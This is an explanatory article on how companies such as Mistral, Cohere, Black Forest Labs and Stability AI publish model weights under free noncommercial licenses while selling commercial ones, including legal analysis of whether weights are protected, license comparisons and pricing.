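# Open-weight AI models with free noncommercial licenses and paid commercial licenses

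## What is being sold when the weights are free to download?

Since late 2023, several AI companies have published models that anyone may download and use for free in research or personal projects, while charging businesses to use the same models in their work. The main examples are Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Mistral AI, a Paris developer of language models; Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the FLUX image models; and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. The practice is still changing. In 2026 Cohere released a flagship model under Apache 2.0, a standard license that allows commercial use with few conditions. Mistral released its largest model under terms that require payment only from companies that sell access to it as a hosted service, and Black Forest Labs introduced a new license.

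### Weights and licenses

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces useful text or images. Mistral AI's 2025 documentation page *Model weights* lists Ministral 8B at 8 billion weights and a minimum of 24 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, and Mistral Large at 123 billion weights and 250 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and the hardware can run the model and change it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

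Many companies never release that file. They keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can count each request, bill for it, or close an account. Schönherr's *Licences for local AI models* (2025), a note from an Austrian law firm, points out that secrecy gives such a company a monopoly over its model even without intellectual property law. Publishing the weights ends that monopoly. A user who runs the model on their own or rented machines (self-hosting) no longer needs the developer, and the developer cannot see what the user does. But the user takes on some risk. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, many providers of closed models promise to cover customers who are sued over the model's output, whereas open-weight licenses typically disclaim all liability.

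"Open-weight" means only that people can download the weights. The license sets out the developer's permissions and conditions for using them. A permissive license such as Apache 2.0 or MIT allows nearly any use, including business use. A noncommercial license grants free use only for purposes it defines as noncommercial. The software that loads the weights does not check whether the user has complied, and the model runs either way, as the engineering blog TianPan.co (2026) observes. Once someone has downloaded the file, a license cannot physically prevent any use and at most gives the developer a legal claim afterwards.

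### From trial to purchase

Offering one work under two licenses, one free with limits and one paid without them, is called dual licensing. For weights it goes like this:

1. The developer owns the rights in the weights, or at least claims to.
2. It publishes the file under a noncommercial license.
3. The user accepts the terms, often with a click. To get Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a visitor has to log in, hand over contact details and press a button marked "Agree", which signifies acceptance of the noncommercial license.
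4. A business that wants to do something the free license withholds buys a commercial license from the developer.

Alder Claims, an invented firm, writes software for insurers and wants a model to summarize accident reports. The reports contain medical details, so Alder would rather run the model itself than send them to an outside service. One of its engineers downloads Ministral 8B, which Mistral offered under its free research license, and tries it at home on public documents, purely out of curiosity. The license covers this use because it is personal research.

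On Monday she wants to run it on fifty of Alder's old reports to see whether a product is feasible. Mistral AI's free research license does not cover this test, because it excludes any testing or proof of concept meant to generate revenue, as well as use by company employees in their daily tasks. Alder therefore needs permission for the pilot as well as for the finished product. It applies through a contact form, and the license lets Mistral refuse at its sole discretion. If the two agree on terms, Alder signs a commercial license and builds its product.

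Signing a commercial license doesn't change the weights on Alder's disk, and the engineer would get the same file by downloading it again. The contract may include support or other extras, but Alder is mainly buying permission. Mistral agrees not to treat Alder's business use as a breach of contract or an infringement, which is valuable to a firm whose customers have lawyers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the license as the first legal issue many organizations face with an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation, and warns that the terms are increasingly customized.

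### The software precedent

Software companies sold licenses for freely available code long before anyone sold language models. MySQL AB, a Swedish company, offered its MySQL database under both the GNU General Public License (GPL) and a paid commercial license. Trolltech, a Norwegian company, did much the same with Qt, its toolkit for building graphical programs.

The GPL is an open source license in the strict sense: anyone may use the program for any purpose, including commercial ones. But a company that distributes a product built from GPL code must offer its customers the product's source code under the same license. Companies that wanted to keep their code secret paid MySQL AB for an exemption from this requirement.

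If Alder had used MySQL to store accident reports on its own servers, it would have owed nothing. If it had shipped insurers a program with MySQL built in, it could have either published the program's source code or paid to be released from that duty. The research license for Ministral 8B offers no such choice. Business use requires a paid license even if the company shares its code, so Mistral's customers are paying for permission to use the model commercially.

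The GPL let a program spread through businesses before any of them paid, and only those shipping closed products ever had to. A noncommercial license doesn't allow free business use, so the developer gives up much of that adoption but can ask many more firms for money. A company that declined to pay MySQL AB could give the public its code instead, an option that a noncommercial license doesn't offer. Violations can also be harder to detect, because a firm that runs a model on internal documents leaves little for an outsider to find, whereas someone who suspects a GPL violation can often get the product and inspect it.

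In a Hugging Face complaint titled *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, JLouisBiz urged Stability AI to move closer to the older arrangement by releasing the basic model under a free-software license and selling specialized models, extra features and support. Stability AI's license already allows commercial use, but companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue have to pay for it. A free-software license would remove that limit for the basic model. The arrangement would still differ from the older one because the law protects code much more clearly than weights.

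### Does anyone own the weights?

The GPL relies on copyright. Copyright covers the code that programmers write, so someone who ignores the license's conditions has no permission to copy it. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for an open source license in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two reasons why US copyright probably does not cover weights. Copyright requires a human author, but developers choose only the data and the method, and an automated process sets the individual numbers. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights arguably fall into that category. An obvious objection is that compiled software is also a string of numbers that people cannot read, and a US court held in 1983 that copyright protects it. Henderson and Lemley answer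 that a compiled program is a translation of something a person wrote, and that weights have no such human-written original.

I̶n̶ 

Two further works take the same view. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, classifies weights as functional rather than expressive, and so outside copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent and considers copyright protection unlikely, but it cites Henderson and Lemley for this and so adds little independent support.

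European law raises similar doubts. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a blog post from January 2024, identifies the functional nature of weights as the hardest obstacle to copyright, because EU copyright does not cover expression dictated by technical function. The post suggests the EU's separate database right as a substitute. This right lasts 15 years and lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it, provided the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents.

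Whether a weights file qualifies for the right is uncertain. The EU's Court of Justice has held that only money spent collecting or organizing existing data counts, not money spent creating data, and training looks a lot like creation. The post argues that training organizes information already present in the training data, which seems a weak argument but not a hopeless one. Only EU-based makers can hold the right, so Mistral could try to claim it, but Cohere, a Canadian company, could not.

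### Falling back on contract

Developers also rely on contracts because a contract requires only an agreement, not an author or a database. Clause 1.2 of the Mistral research license treats accessing, using, modifying or distributing the model as acceptance. Clause 1.1 applies the agreement to any use "regardless of the source" of the copy. If a user breaches the terms, Mistral may terminate the license, and the user must then stop using the model and delete every copy. French law governs the agreement, and the courts of Paris have exclusive jurisdiction.

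In the United States, federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name. Henderson and Lemley think noncommercial terms are more likely to survive preemption than bans on building competing models, because "free unless commercial" resembles an ordinary promise to pay. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a term against commercial use of a database, and courts that follow that decision would almost certainly uphold similar terms for weights against a preemption challenge.

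Other courts might not. In 2024 a federal judge in California threw out claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had copied public posts and sold the data, reasoning that X was trying to build a private copyright system over material it did not own. X's wish to be paid counted against it. Henderson and Lemley add that a developer who simply wants payment could ask for payment, whereas a noncommercial term shuts some users out at any price. I

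f Mistral sued in Paris under its own license, this American doctrine would have no direct role.

The problem is harder when a copy reaches a stranger. Suppose Alder's engineer passes the file to a friend without the license text, and the friend's company uses it. If copyright or the database right covers the weights, Mistral needs no agreement with that company, because such rights bind everyone. If neither does, Mistral has to show that the company accepted the terms. Clauses 1.1 and 1.2 are written for this situation, but they are part of the contract and bind only those who agreed to it. Clause 2.2 requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the license, so that later recipients at least have notice of the terms. The engineer broke that rule, and Mistral could pursue a claim against her, but she probably has little money, and the company profiting from the model would keep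 using it.

Schönherr reaches much the same conclusion under Austrian law: the developer would have to prove the contract, the user has little reason to admit to one, and the terms would be unlikely to bind people who got the model through unofficial channels. Such channels are common, as Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licenses. They also think US statutes against hacking and breaking digital locks offer developers little help, because downloading a file the developer has published requires neither.

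### Enforcement so far

As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a noncommercial license for published weights binds the people who download them. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. There seems to be no public record of a later suit over a weight license, though private settlements would not appear in that record.

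Developers have responded to unauthorized copies by sending letters. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who agreed to a noncommercial license. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan, and users were soon hosting copies elsewhere. Meta responded with takedown requests. The code-hosting site GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) to a network of 403 repositories. This shows that a copyright claim can get material removed, but a host can act on such a notice without deciding whether the copyright exists.

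Mistral took a leak of its own more lightly. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer posted a compressed copy of one of its unreleased models. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did not ask for the post to be removed, but commented on it that the author "might consider attribution".

The evidence for a more recent case is thin. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post that was online by May 2026, reports that the small software project Heretic took down its modified versions of Meta's Llama models after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. If that account is right, the notice was enough to get the models removed. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* confirms the notice but says the project had not yet decided how to respond and that the exact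 legal claims were not public.

In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that a rival app had used the architecture and parameters of an image-effects model belonging to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The court protected the model under unfair competition law but declined to protect it under copyright, according to China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*. The case did not involve a license, but it suggests that a developer could protect a model without relying on copyright or contract, at least in China and against a direct competitor.

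European judges have disagreed over whether weights can contain unlawful copies of other people's works. A Munich court held in July 2026 that they can, in a music case summarized by Reed Smith. The UK High Court had earlier rejected that argument in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, The Decoder reports. Neither ruling settles whether a developer owns the weights it publishes.

Developers have reasons to avoid testing that question in court. Many of them train on material copied from the web, sometimes against the terms of the sites they copy from, and Henderson and Lemley think such a company would be an unsympathetic plaintiff. It would also risk a precedent that weakens every developer's terms, including the restrictions its own customers buy commercial licenses to avoid.

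## What may a user do without paying?

Whether or not a court would enforce these licenses, a user who wants to comply has to work from the text, and the four companies draw the line between free and paid use in different places. Black Forest Labs, for instance, lets a for-profit company test its noncommercial models for free, while Mistral's research license does not. The standard free licenses up to early 2026 compare as follows:

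| Use | Mistral Research License | Cohere's CC-BY-NC 4.0 | FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | Stability AI Community License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes, if unconnected to business | Yes, if not primarily commercial | Yes | Yes |
| Personal use | Personal research only | Yes | Yes, including hobbies and entertainment | Yes |
| Trials inside a company | No | Unclear | Yes, outside production | Yes below $1 million in revenue, unclear above |
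| Sale of outputs | No | No according to staff, less clear from the text | Disputed | Yes below $1 million |
| Derivatives | For research only | Noncommercial only | Noncommercial only | Any purpose below $1 million |
| Hosting for customers | No, even free of charge | No | No | Yes below $1 million |

### Where commercial use begins

Mistral has set limits on free use twice, first in May 2024, when it released Codestral, a model for writing code, under a new Non-Production License (Mistral AI, 2024). Clause 3.2 allowed testing, research, personal use and evaluation, as long as these stayed in a "non-production environment", roughly a setting that no live business depends on. It also barred anyone from supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. In a blog post, *Codestral*, Willison called the license "extremely restrictive". It was for a developer hoping to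 ship a product, but it would probably have allowed Alder's Monday test on fifty old accident reports.

The later Research License, which covers Ministral 8B, is stricter. Evaluation is no longer a permitted purpose in its own right. The use must be personal, scientific or academic research with no connection, even an indirect one, to commercial activity. The license doesn't clearly cover a hobbyist who asks the model for a birthday poem, because that isn't obviously research, though Mistral AI is unlikely to object.

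Cohere published its Command R and Command A language models under CC-BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons license more often used for photographs and writing, and added an acceptable use policy. Cohere's text defines noncommercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This test depends on the purpose of the use rather than on who the user is, so a bank publishing a study could qualify, while a charity selling subscriptions could fall outside the definition. Because of the word "primarily", the license also allows some incidental commercial benefit, which Mistral's wording doesn't. However, the definition is vague because it doesn't list examples of business use, and the license has no terms on trials.

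Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* lists the permitted uses. Individuals may use the model for study, hobbies and private entertainment, for-profit companies may test and evaluate it outside production, and charities may use it for charitable work. None of them may receive direct or indirect payment from that use. The free license excludes any use that earns revenue or reaches end users, as well as training other models for commercial use. Separate clauses prohibit military use, surveillance and biometric processing.

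Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* keeps this structure but also requires free users to run content filters or check each image for unlawful or infringing content before sharing it, even privately. They must also label images as AI-generated where the law requires it. According to the FLUX.2 [dev] model card reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to verify that they filter or review.

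Stability AI started with a subscription. In December 2023 Stability AI introduced a membership with three tiers:

- Non-Commercial, free, for personal use and research.
- Professional, $20 a month, for creators, developers and startups that wanted to self-host the company's core models commercially.
- Enterprise, at a negotiated price, for larger companies, with the option of extra support and engineering help.

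In July 2024, Stability AI (2024) published a Community License that made commercial use free for users with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Commercial users have to register. The limit applies to all revenue, including revenue unrelated to the model and the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common majority control. A bakery chain with $3 million in annual sales therefore needs an enterprise license to illustrate its menus with the model. A startup with no revenue can use the model for free, even if it has raised a lot of money from investors.

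### Selling what the model makes

Many users want only the images or text a model produces. Under Stability AI's license, users own their outputs, as far as the law permits, and those below the threshold may sell them. Users may not use the outputs to create or improve any foundation model except Stability AI's own models and their derivatives.

Clause 4.2 of Mistral's license, by contrast, puts outputs under the same research-only limit as the model, although Mistral claims no ownership of them. A user could therefore own a text and still breach the agreement by selling it. The restriction probably does not bind a buyer who has never used the model, such as a magazine, because that buyer has not accepted the terms.

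Cohere's position is less clear. In *Question*, a Hugging Face thread, mrfakename asked whether the noncommercial license barred only commercial hosting or also commercial use of the output. A Cohere employee replied that it barred both and referred anyone who wanted an exception to the sales team.

The license text gives little support to that answer, because it never mentions outputs. It lets users copy and share the licensed material, and make and share "adapted material", only for noncommercial purposes. Adapted material is a copyrighted work that modifies the original in a way that needs the owner's permission, such as a translation of a novel. An accident summary written by Command R contains no modified weights, so it almost certainly isn't adapted material.

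Cohere could make a better argument. A computer has to copy the weights into memory to run them, and the license permits copying only for noncommercial purposes. Someone who runs Command R to sell the text it produces is therefore copying the weights for a commercial purpose, whatever the status of the text. On this reading, the staff member was right about most businesses. But the breach would be running the model for a commercial purpose, so a student who ran it for genuine research could later sell the resulting text.

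This argument works only if copyright or the database right covers weights, because section 8 does not restrict any use that is lawful without permission. A forum reply cannot change the license's terms, because section 7 treats any arrangement outside the license as separate from it. But the license incorporates the acceptable use policy as a condition, so a limit on outputs in that policy would apply.

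The longest argument has been over FLUX. Clause 2(d) of the original FLUX.1 [dev] license lets users use output "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)", except where the license expressly prohibits it. Section 4 prohibits commercial use of "any data produced by" the model, which surely includes images. The definition of noncommercial purpose also excludes anyone who receives payment arising from the model's output. Taken strictly, these two provisions cancel nearly everything that clause 2(d) grants.

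In another Hugging Face thread, *Commercial?*, MichaelBarryUK asked whether the terms were commercial or noncommercial. One reply proposed a compromise in which offering the model as a service would count as commercial use, but selling images you generated yourself would be allowed. A Black Forest Labs employee answered only that the license covers the matter, then closed the discussion.

On June 26, 2025, Black Forest Labs posted version 1.1 of the license, which removed the sentence permitting commercial use of outputs. In the thread *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*, Dodome asked whether the permission still stood, since the model's page still advertised it. A saved copy of the thread contains no reply from the company. The company's announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, did not mention the removal. It listed four changes to the license: a clearer definition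 of noncommercial purpose, content filters, labeling of AI images, and clarified restrictions.

Dodome took the deletion to mean that the noncommercial restriction now covered outputs. Another participant disagreed for two reasons. The first was that version 1.1 had also removed outputs from the payment test, which now covered only payment from using the model, derivatives or content filters. This is a good argument, although the participant conceded that money from selling an image might still "arise from" using the model. The second was that the indemnity clause lists "Output, results or data", which suggests that "data" in section 4 means something other than images. This argument is weak, since lawyers often use overlapping words in indemnity clauses.

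The sentence is back in clause 2(d) of version 2.1, which defines the model to include every numbered FLUX [dev] release. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* page still made the same promise in July 2026. Section 4 still prohibits commercial use of data produced by the model, so the license again contradicts itself, as the original did.

The license probably lets users sell their images. Otherwise the words "including for commercial purposes" would add almost nothing, and courts generally try to give every clause some effect. But clause 2(b) still limits running the model to noncommercial purposes, so a hobbyist who gets an unexpected offer for a finished picture has a stronger case for selling it than an artist who generates one to order.

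The company's help pages suggest that commercial use of outputs requires payment. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* lists it among the rights that come with a paid self-hosting license. This suggests that free users don't have that right, though sellers often restate rights a customer already has. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*, updated in June 2026, includes a table saying that commercial use of FLUX.2 [dev] on one's own machine requires a commercial license. The table doesn't distinguish between using the model and using its images.

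Users can disagree about whether paying a hosting service gives them commercial rights. In *Commercial usage enquiry*, also on Hugging Face, one user said that FLUX images come with commercial rights only if both the fine-tuning and the generation happen on Replicate, a service that runs models for customers. Another replied that Replicate's page for the model listed the noncommercial license.

### Fine-tuned versions and hosting

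Fine-tuning a model doesn't exempt users from any of these licenses. Mistral's research limit applies to a derivative no matter who made it. Whoever fine-tunes a model may add terms to the new version, but Mistral's terms still cover the original model, and a company may not distribute the result even for free. Black Forest Labs lets users share derivatives for noncommercial purposes if they pass on the license and state that they changed the model.

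Stability AI lets users own the derivatives they create, but it defines "derivative" broadly. A new model trained on the output of a Stability AI model counts as one, even if it contains none of the original weights.

Cohere's license treats a fine-tuned model as adapted material only if the changes needed permission under copyright or a similar right. They may not have, because it's unclear whether anyone owns weights. If the changes did need permission, the user may share the fine-tuned model for noncommercial purposes. Unlike the GPL, the license doesn't require the user to publish that model on the same terms.

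A license that only banned redistributing the weights would not cover hosting, because a host's customers never receive them. Mistral's license explicitly names hosted services. Cohere can rely on the copying argument, which is stronger for hosting than for a single text because a host keeps a copy of the weights on its servers to earn money. Black Forest Labs' definition of permitted use excludes direct interaction with end users. Taken literally, this also excludes a hobbyist's free website where visitors make pictures, even though the same definition permits hobby projects. The license doesn't resolve this conflict.

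These questions don't arise for the smaller version of FLUX.2 [klein], which Black Forest Labs released in January 2026. It has 4 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 license, so anyone may sell its images or host it. The larger version, with 9 billion weights, came under the noncommercial license. FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-weight model released two months earlier, is also noncommercial, and users must get past an access gate to download it, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry.

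The licenses also differ in how easily a free user can lose the right to keep using the model. Black Forest Labs may end the free license at any time by giving notice, even without a breach. Mistral may end its license only if the user breaches it. Cohere's license is irrevocable for users who comply, and a user who breaks the terms regains the rights automatically by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it.

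### Four users

A doctoral student who studies how models fail may use Mistral's models without paying, because the license explicitly covers academic research. If a company funds her project, however, the work may be indirectly connected to business and so not be covered. Under Cohere's terms, the funding matters only if the research is primarily for commercial advantage.

The FLUX license is awkward for a doctoral student. It permits personal research unconnected to "employment responsibilities", but in much of Europe doctoral students are university employees. A university that is a charity can probably rely on the provision for charities, but one that isn't fits none of the categories neatly. Black Forest Labs advertises the model as free for research, so this gap looks like careless drafting, and the student can reasonably use the model.

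Stability AI also permits research, but if a researcher accepts the terms on her university's behalf, "You" includes the university, whose annual revenue is almost certainly more than $1 million. The threshold clause ends "any licenses" once revenue passes that figure. She is better off accepting the terms in her own name, if the work really is hers and not the university's.

A freelance illustrator sells pictures with short texts to accompany them. Stability AI's terms suit her best because she registers, pays nothing and owns the results. The Professional membership would have cost her $240 a year. With FLUX.2 [dev], she faces the dispute over outputs, and she is on the weaker side of it because she generates pictures to sell. She could switch to [klein] 4B or use Black Forest Labs' paid online service, where the price of each image includes commercial rights. For the texts, Mistral's research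 license is no use to her. Cohere's staff would refer her to the sales team, and the license supports that position to the extent that she runs the model for profit.

Suppose an engineer at a bank wants to test a model before anyone signs a contract. Black Forest Labs' license most clearly allows this, provided the test stays out of production and away from customers. The test can't include face recognition, because the license bans biometric processing. Mistral's Research License clearly forbids the test, even if it falls outside the engineer's daily tasks and aims only to cut costs, because it is still connected to business operations. Mistral's older Non-Production License would have allowed it.

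Under Cohere's license, the answer depends on how one describes the trial. The bank's immediate purpose is to learn something, but it wants to use what it learns for commercial advantage. A trial to choose a product for the bank probably fails the test, while a benchmark that the bank publishes probably passes. Most trials fall between these two, and the license gives no guidance on them.

Stability AI's license is unclear on whether the engineer may go ahead. It lists "evaluation and testing" as an example of noncommercial use, which suggests that the engineer may. But the bank's revenue is far above $1 million, and the threshold clause ends "any licenses" under the agreement, which would include the noncommercial one. The clause may apply only to the commercial license, since it appears in the section on commercial use. However, the agreement's introduction offers free access to people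 and organizations below the limit, but not to those above it. The bank's lawyers would be sensible to get written confirmation before the engineer downloads anything.

A startup that wants to fine-tune a model and host it for paying customers has the fewest choices. Mistral's research license, Cohere's license and the FLUX noncommercial license all prohibit this. Launching for free wouldn't help much. Mistral's license also bars companies from free hosting, the FLUX license excludes use that reaches end users, and a free trial meant to win customers still aims at commercial advantage under Cohere's definition. The standard paid license for FLUX [dev] models lets the startup build the model into its own app, but the startup has to negotiate separately to sell other developers direct access through an API (a connection for software).

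The startup can still use [klein] 4B and Stability AI's models. To use Stability AI's models, it must register, include the license and display "Powered by Stability AI". Its customers don't need their own licenses if they receive the model as part of a finished product. If the startup's annual revenue, including that of any affiliates, passes $1 million, the free license ends that day and the startup must stop using the model and delete it. It can apply for an enterprise license, but Stability AI may refuse. The agreement has no grace period and doesn't define "annual", which could mean a calendar year, a financial year or the previous twelve months.

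## Why do companies choose this arrangement, and why have some changed it?

A company that publishes its weights gives away a model that was expensive to train. It hopes that some of the people who download the model for free will later pay for a commercial license or for the company's hosted service. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs*, a profile for investors, describes a loop in which free use makes a model known and shows that it works, which helps the company sell to businesses.

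### From free users to paying customers

Releasing a model's weights for free encourages other developers to support it in their software. Several outside programs could run or fine-tune FLUX 3 Image Klein, an image model with 5.6 billion weights, on the day Black Forest Labs released it in October 2026, according to the company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). JetBrains, LlamaIndex and LangChain, which all make tools for programmers, quickly began integrating Mistral's Codestral after its 2024 release, despite its noncommercial license, VentureBeat (2025) reports. A firm that already uses one of those tools can then try the model with little extra work.

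Sacra also argues that community contributions improve Black Forest Labs' models and cut its research costs. This is an outside analyst's inference, and the saving would be hard to measure. For example, a community member's fine-tuned version that produces comic-book-style images may attract users without the company learning anything it can use in its next model.

A company can also test a free open-weight model on its own files before it talks to a salesperson. Mistral gives up most of this advantage because its research license doesn't allow company trials.

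Black Forest Labs presents Envato, which sells subscriptions to stock photos, templates and fonts, as a customer that tested its models before buying. According to *How Envato Built Its Creative AI Engine on FLUX* (2026), Envato evaluated the models through a third-party platform, then switched to buying directly from Black Forest Labs, which gave it early access to new releases and private connections to the service. FLUX has since produced more than 51 million images for Envato's users. This is decent evidence that firms test before they buy, but poor evidence that free weights win customers, because Envato seems to have tested one hosted version and then bought another. At least one date in the account must also be wrong, because it puts the first tests in early 2023, more than a year before Black Forest Labs launched FLUX.

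The license matters most when someone else wants to sell the same model. If an image costs 0.5 cents to compute, a host that downloaded the weights for free can charge 0.6 cents and make a profit. The developer can match that price, but then it has only 0.1 cents per image to put towards training the next model, an expense the host doesn't have. A license that forbids others from hosting the model prevents this competition.

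Mistral AI introduced its Non-Production License in May 2024 so that businesses that built on its work would help pay for it. The company wrote that it was happy to see partners build "high-margin products" with its models, but that this sometimes failed to contribute to its "success, research, and independence". This complaint applied as much to companies that put a Mistral model inside an app as to rival hosting services. Mistral promised to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0.

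### What permission costs

Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing*, last updated in September 2025, lists a standard price of $999 a month for self-hosting one FLUX [dev] model commercially. This covers up to 100,000 images, and each further image costs $0.01. A customer that makes 250,000 images in a month pays $2,499 ($999 plus 150,000 × $0.01) and supplies its own computers.

By comparison, the company's hosted service charged at least $0.009 in October 2026, including computing, to produce a "1K image" (apparently about a thousand pixels across) with FLUX 3 Image Klein.

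| Images a month | License fee, 2025 | License fee per image | Hosted Klein, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $999 | about $0.10 | $90 |
| 50,000 | $999 | about $0.02 | $450 |
| 100,000 | $999 | about $0.01 | $900 |
| 250,000 | $2,499 | about $0.01 | $2,250 |
| 1,000,000 | $9,999 | about $0.01 | $9,000 |

At these prices the license never becomes cheaper than the hosted service, even if the customer's computers cost nothing. The comparison is slightly biased against the license, because the prices are a year apart and Klein, being much smaller than FLUX.2 [dev], costs less to run. If the hosted price were three cents an image, the license would break even at 33,300 images a month, not counting computing costs.

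Those costs can be low for a small model. Black Forest Labs reports that Klein takes about four seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. At that speed, one card could make 250,000 images in under twelve days.

Firms therefore probably buy the license for reasons other than a low price per image. A retailer, for example, may want to keep photos of unreleased products on its own machines or fine-tune the model on its catalog. The flat fee suits large users better than small ones, but the price per image stops falling at 100,000 images a month, and the company suggests a negotiated deal above a million a month.

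Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026, also require paying customers to report figures such as the number of images they make, or to install tracking software if the company asks. This lets Black Forest Labs measure usage, an ability it lost when it published the weights. The terms leave the fee to a separate price list, so the 2025 prices may no longer apply.

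When the license ends, the customer must delete the model and every version it has fine-tuned, so a retailer that has spent months fine-tuning the model has a strong reason to keep paying.

### Does it pay?

There is little evidence that selling commercial licenses for open weights earns much money. Black Forest Labs has raised more than $450 million, including a $300 million round announced in December 2025 that valued it at $3.25 billion, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The article lists Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the platforms building on the company's models. Investors evidently expect the company to make money, but the funding doesn't show what it earns from licenses, and customers of that size may be paying for hosted or unpublished models instead of the downloadable weights.

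At one cent each, Envato's 51 million images would have brought Black Forest Labs about $510,000 over the whole relationship. Envato may pay much more or less, but at that rate Black Forest Labs would need nearly 900 such customers to match the money it has raised.

It is also unclear how much Stability AI, Mistral and Cohere earn from weight licenses, as opposed to hosted services and other work. It is even harder to estimate how much they lose to firms that use the weights without paying, because developers can't see self-hosted use.

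### Stability AI gives up the small fees

Stability AI loosened its terms in July 2024, soon after releasing the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In its *License Update*, the company conceded that the model's commercial license had caused "some confusion and concern". It also admitted that the model had fallen short of users' expectations, with trouble drawing some body poses and handling words rare in its training data.

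The new Community License and its accompanying promises suggest what people had disliked. Stability AI set no limit on the number of images a user could make, and small businesses no longer had to pay. It also promised never to ask users who followed the license to delete their images or fine-tuned models, even if they never paid. That promise is hard to reconcile with the license's rule that a company must delete the model if it outgrows the free tier and doesn't get a paid license.

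Digital Trends' *Stable Diffusion just got better and cheaper* reports "boisterous criticism" from developers, but connects it more with the model's performance than with the license. The unpopular terms and the bad pictures arrived together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the reaction, and developers might have accepted the same license with a better model.

Stability AI's license change makes commercial sense. The company stopped charging hobbyists and freelancers, who make many of the fine-tuned versions that attract other users and whose fees of $20 a month probably wouldn't have paid for much training. It still requires a paid license from companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue, which have more money and more to lose from a lawsuit.

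### Mistral turns to the hosts

Mistral has changed course more often. In early December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use or host it for free. Days later it released Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion weights, under what it called a "modified MIT license". VentureBeat reports that this license gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, even for internal use, and that the same limit applies to fine-tuned versions.

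The threshold of $20 million a month equals $240 million a year, 240 times Stability AI's, so most startups would never reach it. The label still annoyed some developers. An X user, xlr8harder, called it misleading and described the license as proprietary.

Large companies also had ways to avoid the license. They could use Devstral Small 2, a model with 24 billion weights that Mistral released alongside Devstral 2, for free under Apache 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, the small model scored 68.0% and the large one 72.2%, though VentureBeat suspects that the gap would feel wider on long, complicated jobs. Companies could also use Devstral 2 through Mistral's hosted service, which earns Mistral money without a license negotiation.

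Mistral made Mistral Large 4 available for download on October 29, 2026, with a different condition. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License allows companies of any size to use, change and pass on the model, including commercially. But a company that runs a "model as a service" business, either itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate license for any commercial use of Large 4, not only for hosting it.

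This exception applies to businesses that let outsiders use the model through an API or hosted endpoint and largely control its inputs, settings or training data. Products with the model built into particular features fall outside it, so Alder could sell insurers an accident-report summarizer built on Large 4 without paying Mistral. If Alder added a chat box where insurers could ask the model anything, it would be less clear whether Alder owed Mistral money, because the license doesn't define how much control over the inputs is "meaningful". Cornelißen advises companies building that sort of product to ask Mistral first.

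This nearly reverses Mistral's position of 2024, when it wanted a share of the money from profitable products like Alder's summarizer. Mistral now lets Alder keep all of that money.

But Alder would struggle to run the model. Large 4 has about a trillion weights, and its standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 data-center processors. Most firms will rent access from Mistral or from a host that needs Mistral's permission, so Mistral can earn money from most users by restricting hosting. The same restriction on Ministral 8B would probably earn it much less, because that model fits on a single graphics card and firms can more easily run it themselves.

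Nvidia and Microsoft already offer Large 4, which suggests that Mistral has reached terms with them. Mistral has cut the price of its own hosted version from $1.36 per million input tokens (word fragments) at the start of the preview to $0.70. The license protects Mistral from competition by unlicensed hosts of Large 4, but not by hosts of other companies' models.

### Cohere and Black Forest Labs choose differently

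Cohere went furthest in changing this arrangement. On May 20, 2026, it released Command A+, a language model with 218 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, giving up the right to charge for permission to use or host it. VentureBeat, citing a post by chief executive Aidan Gomez, calls this a first for the company. Cohere's research arm had already used the license for Aya, a multilingual model, but Command A+ is a flagship commercial product.

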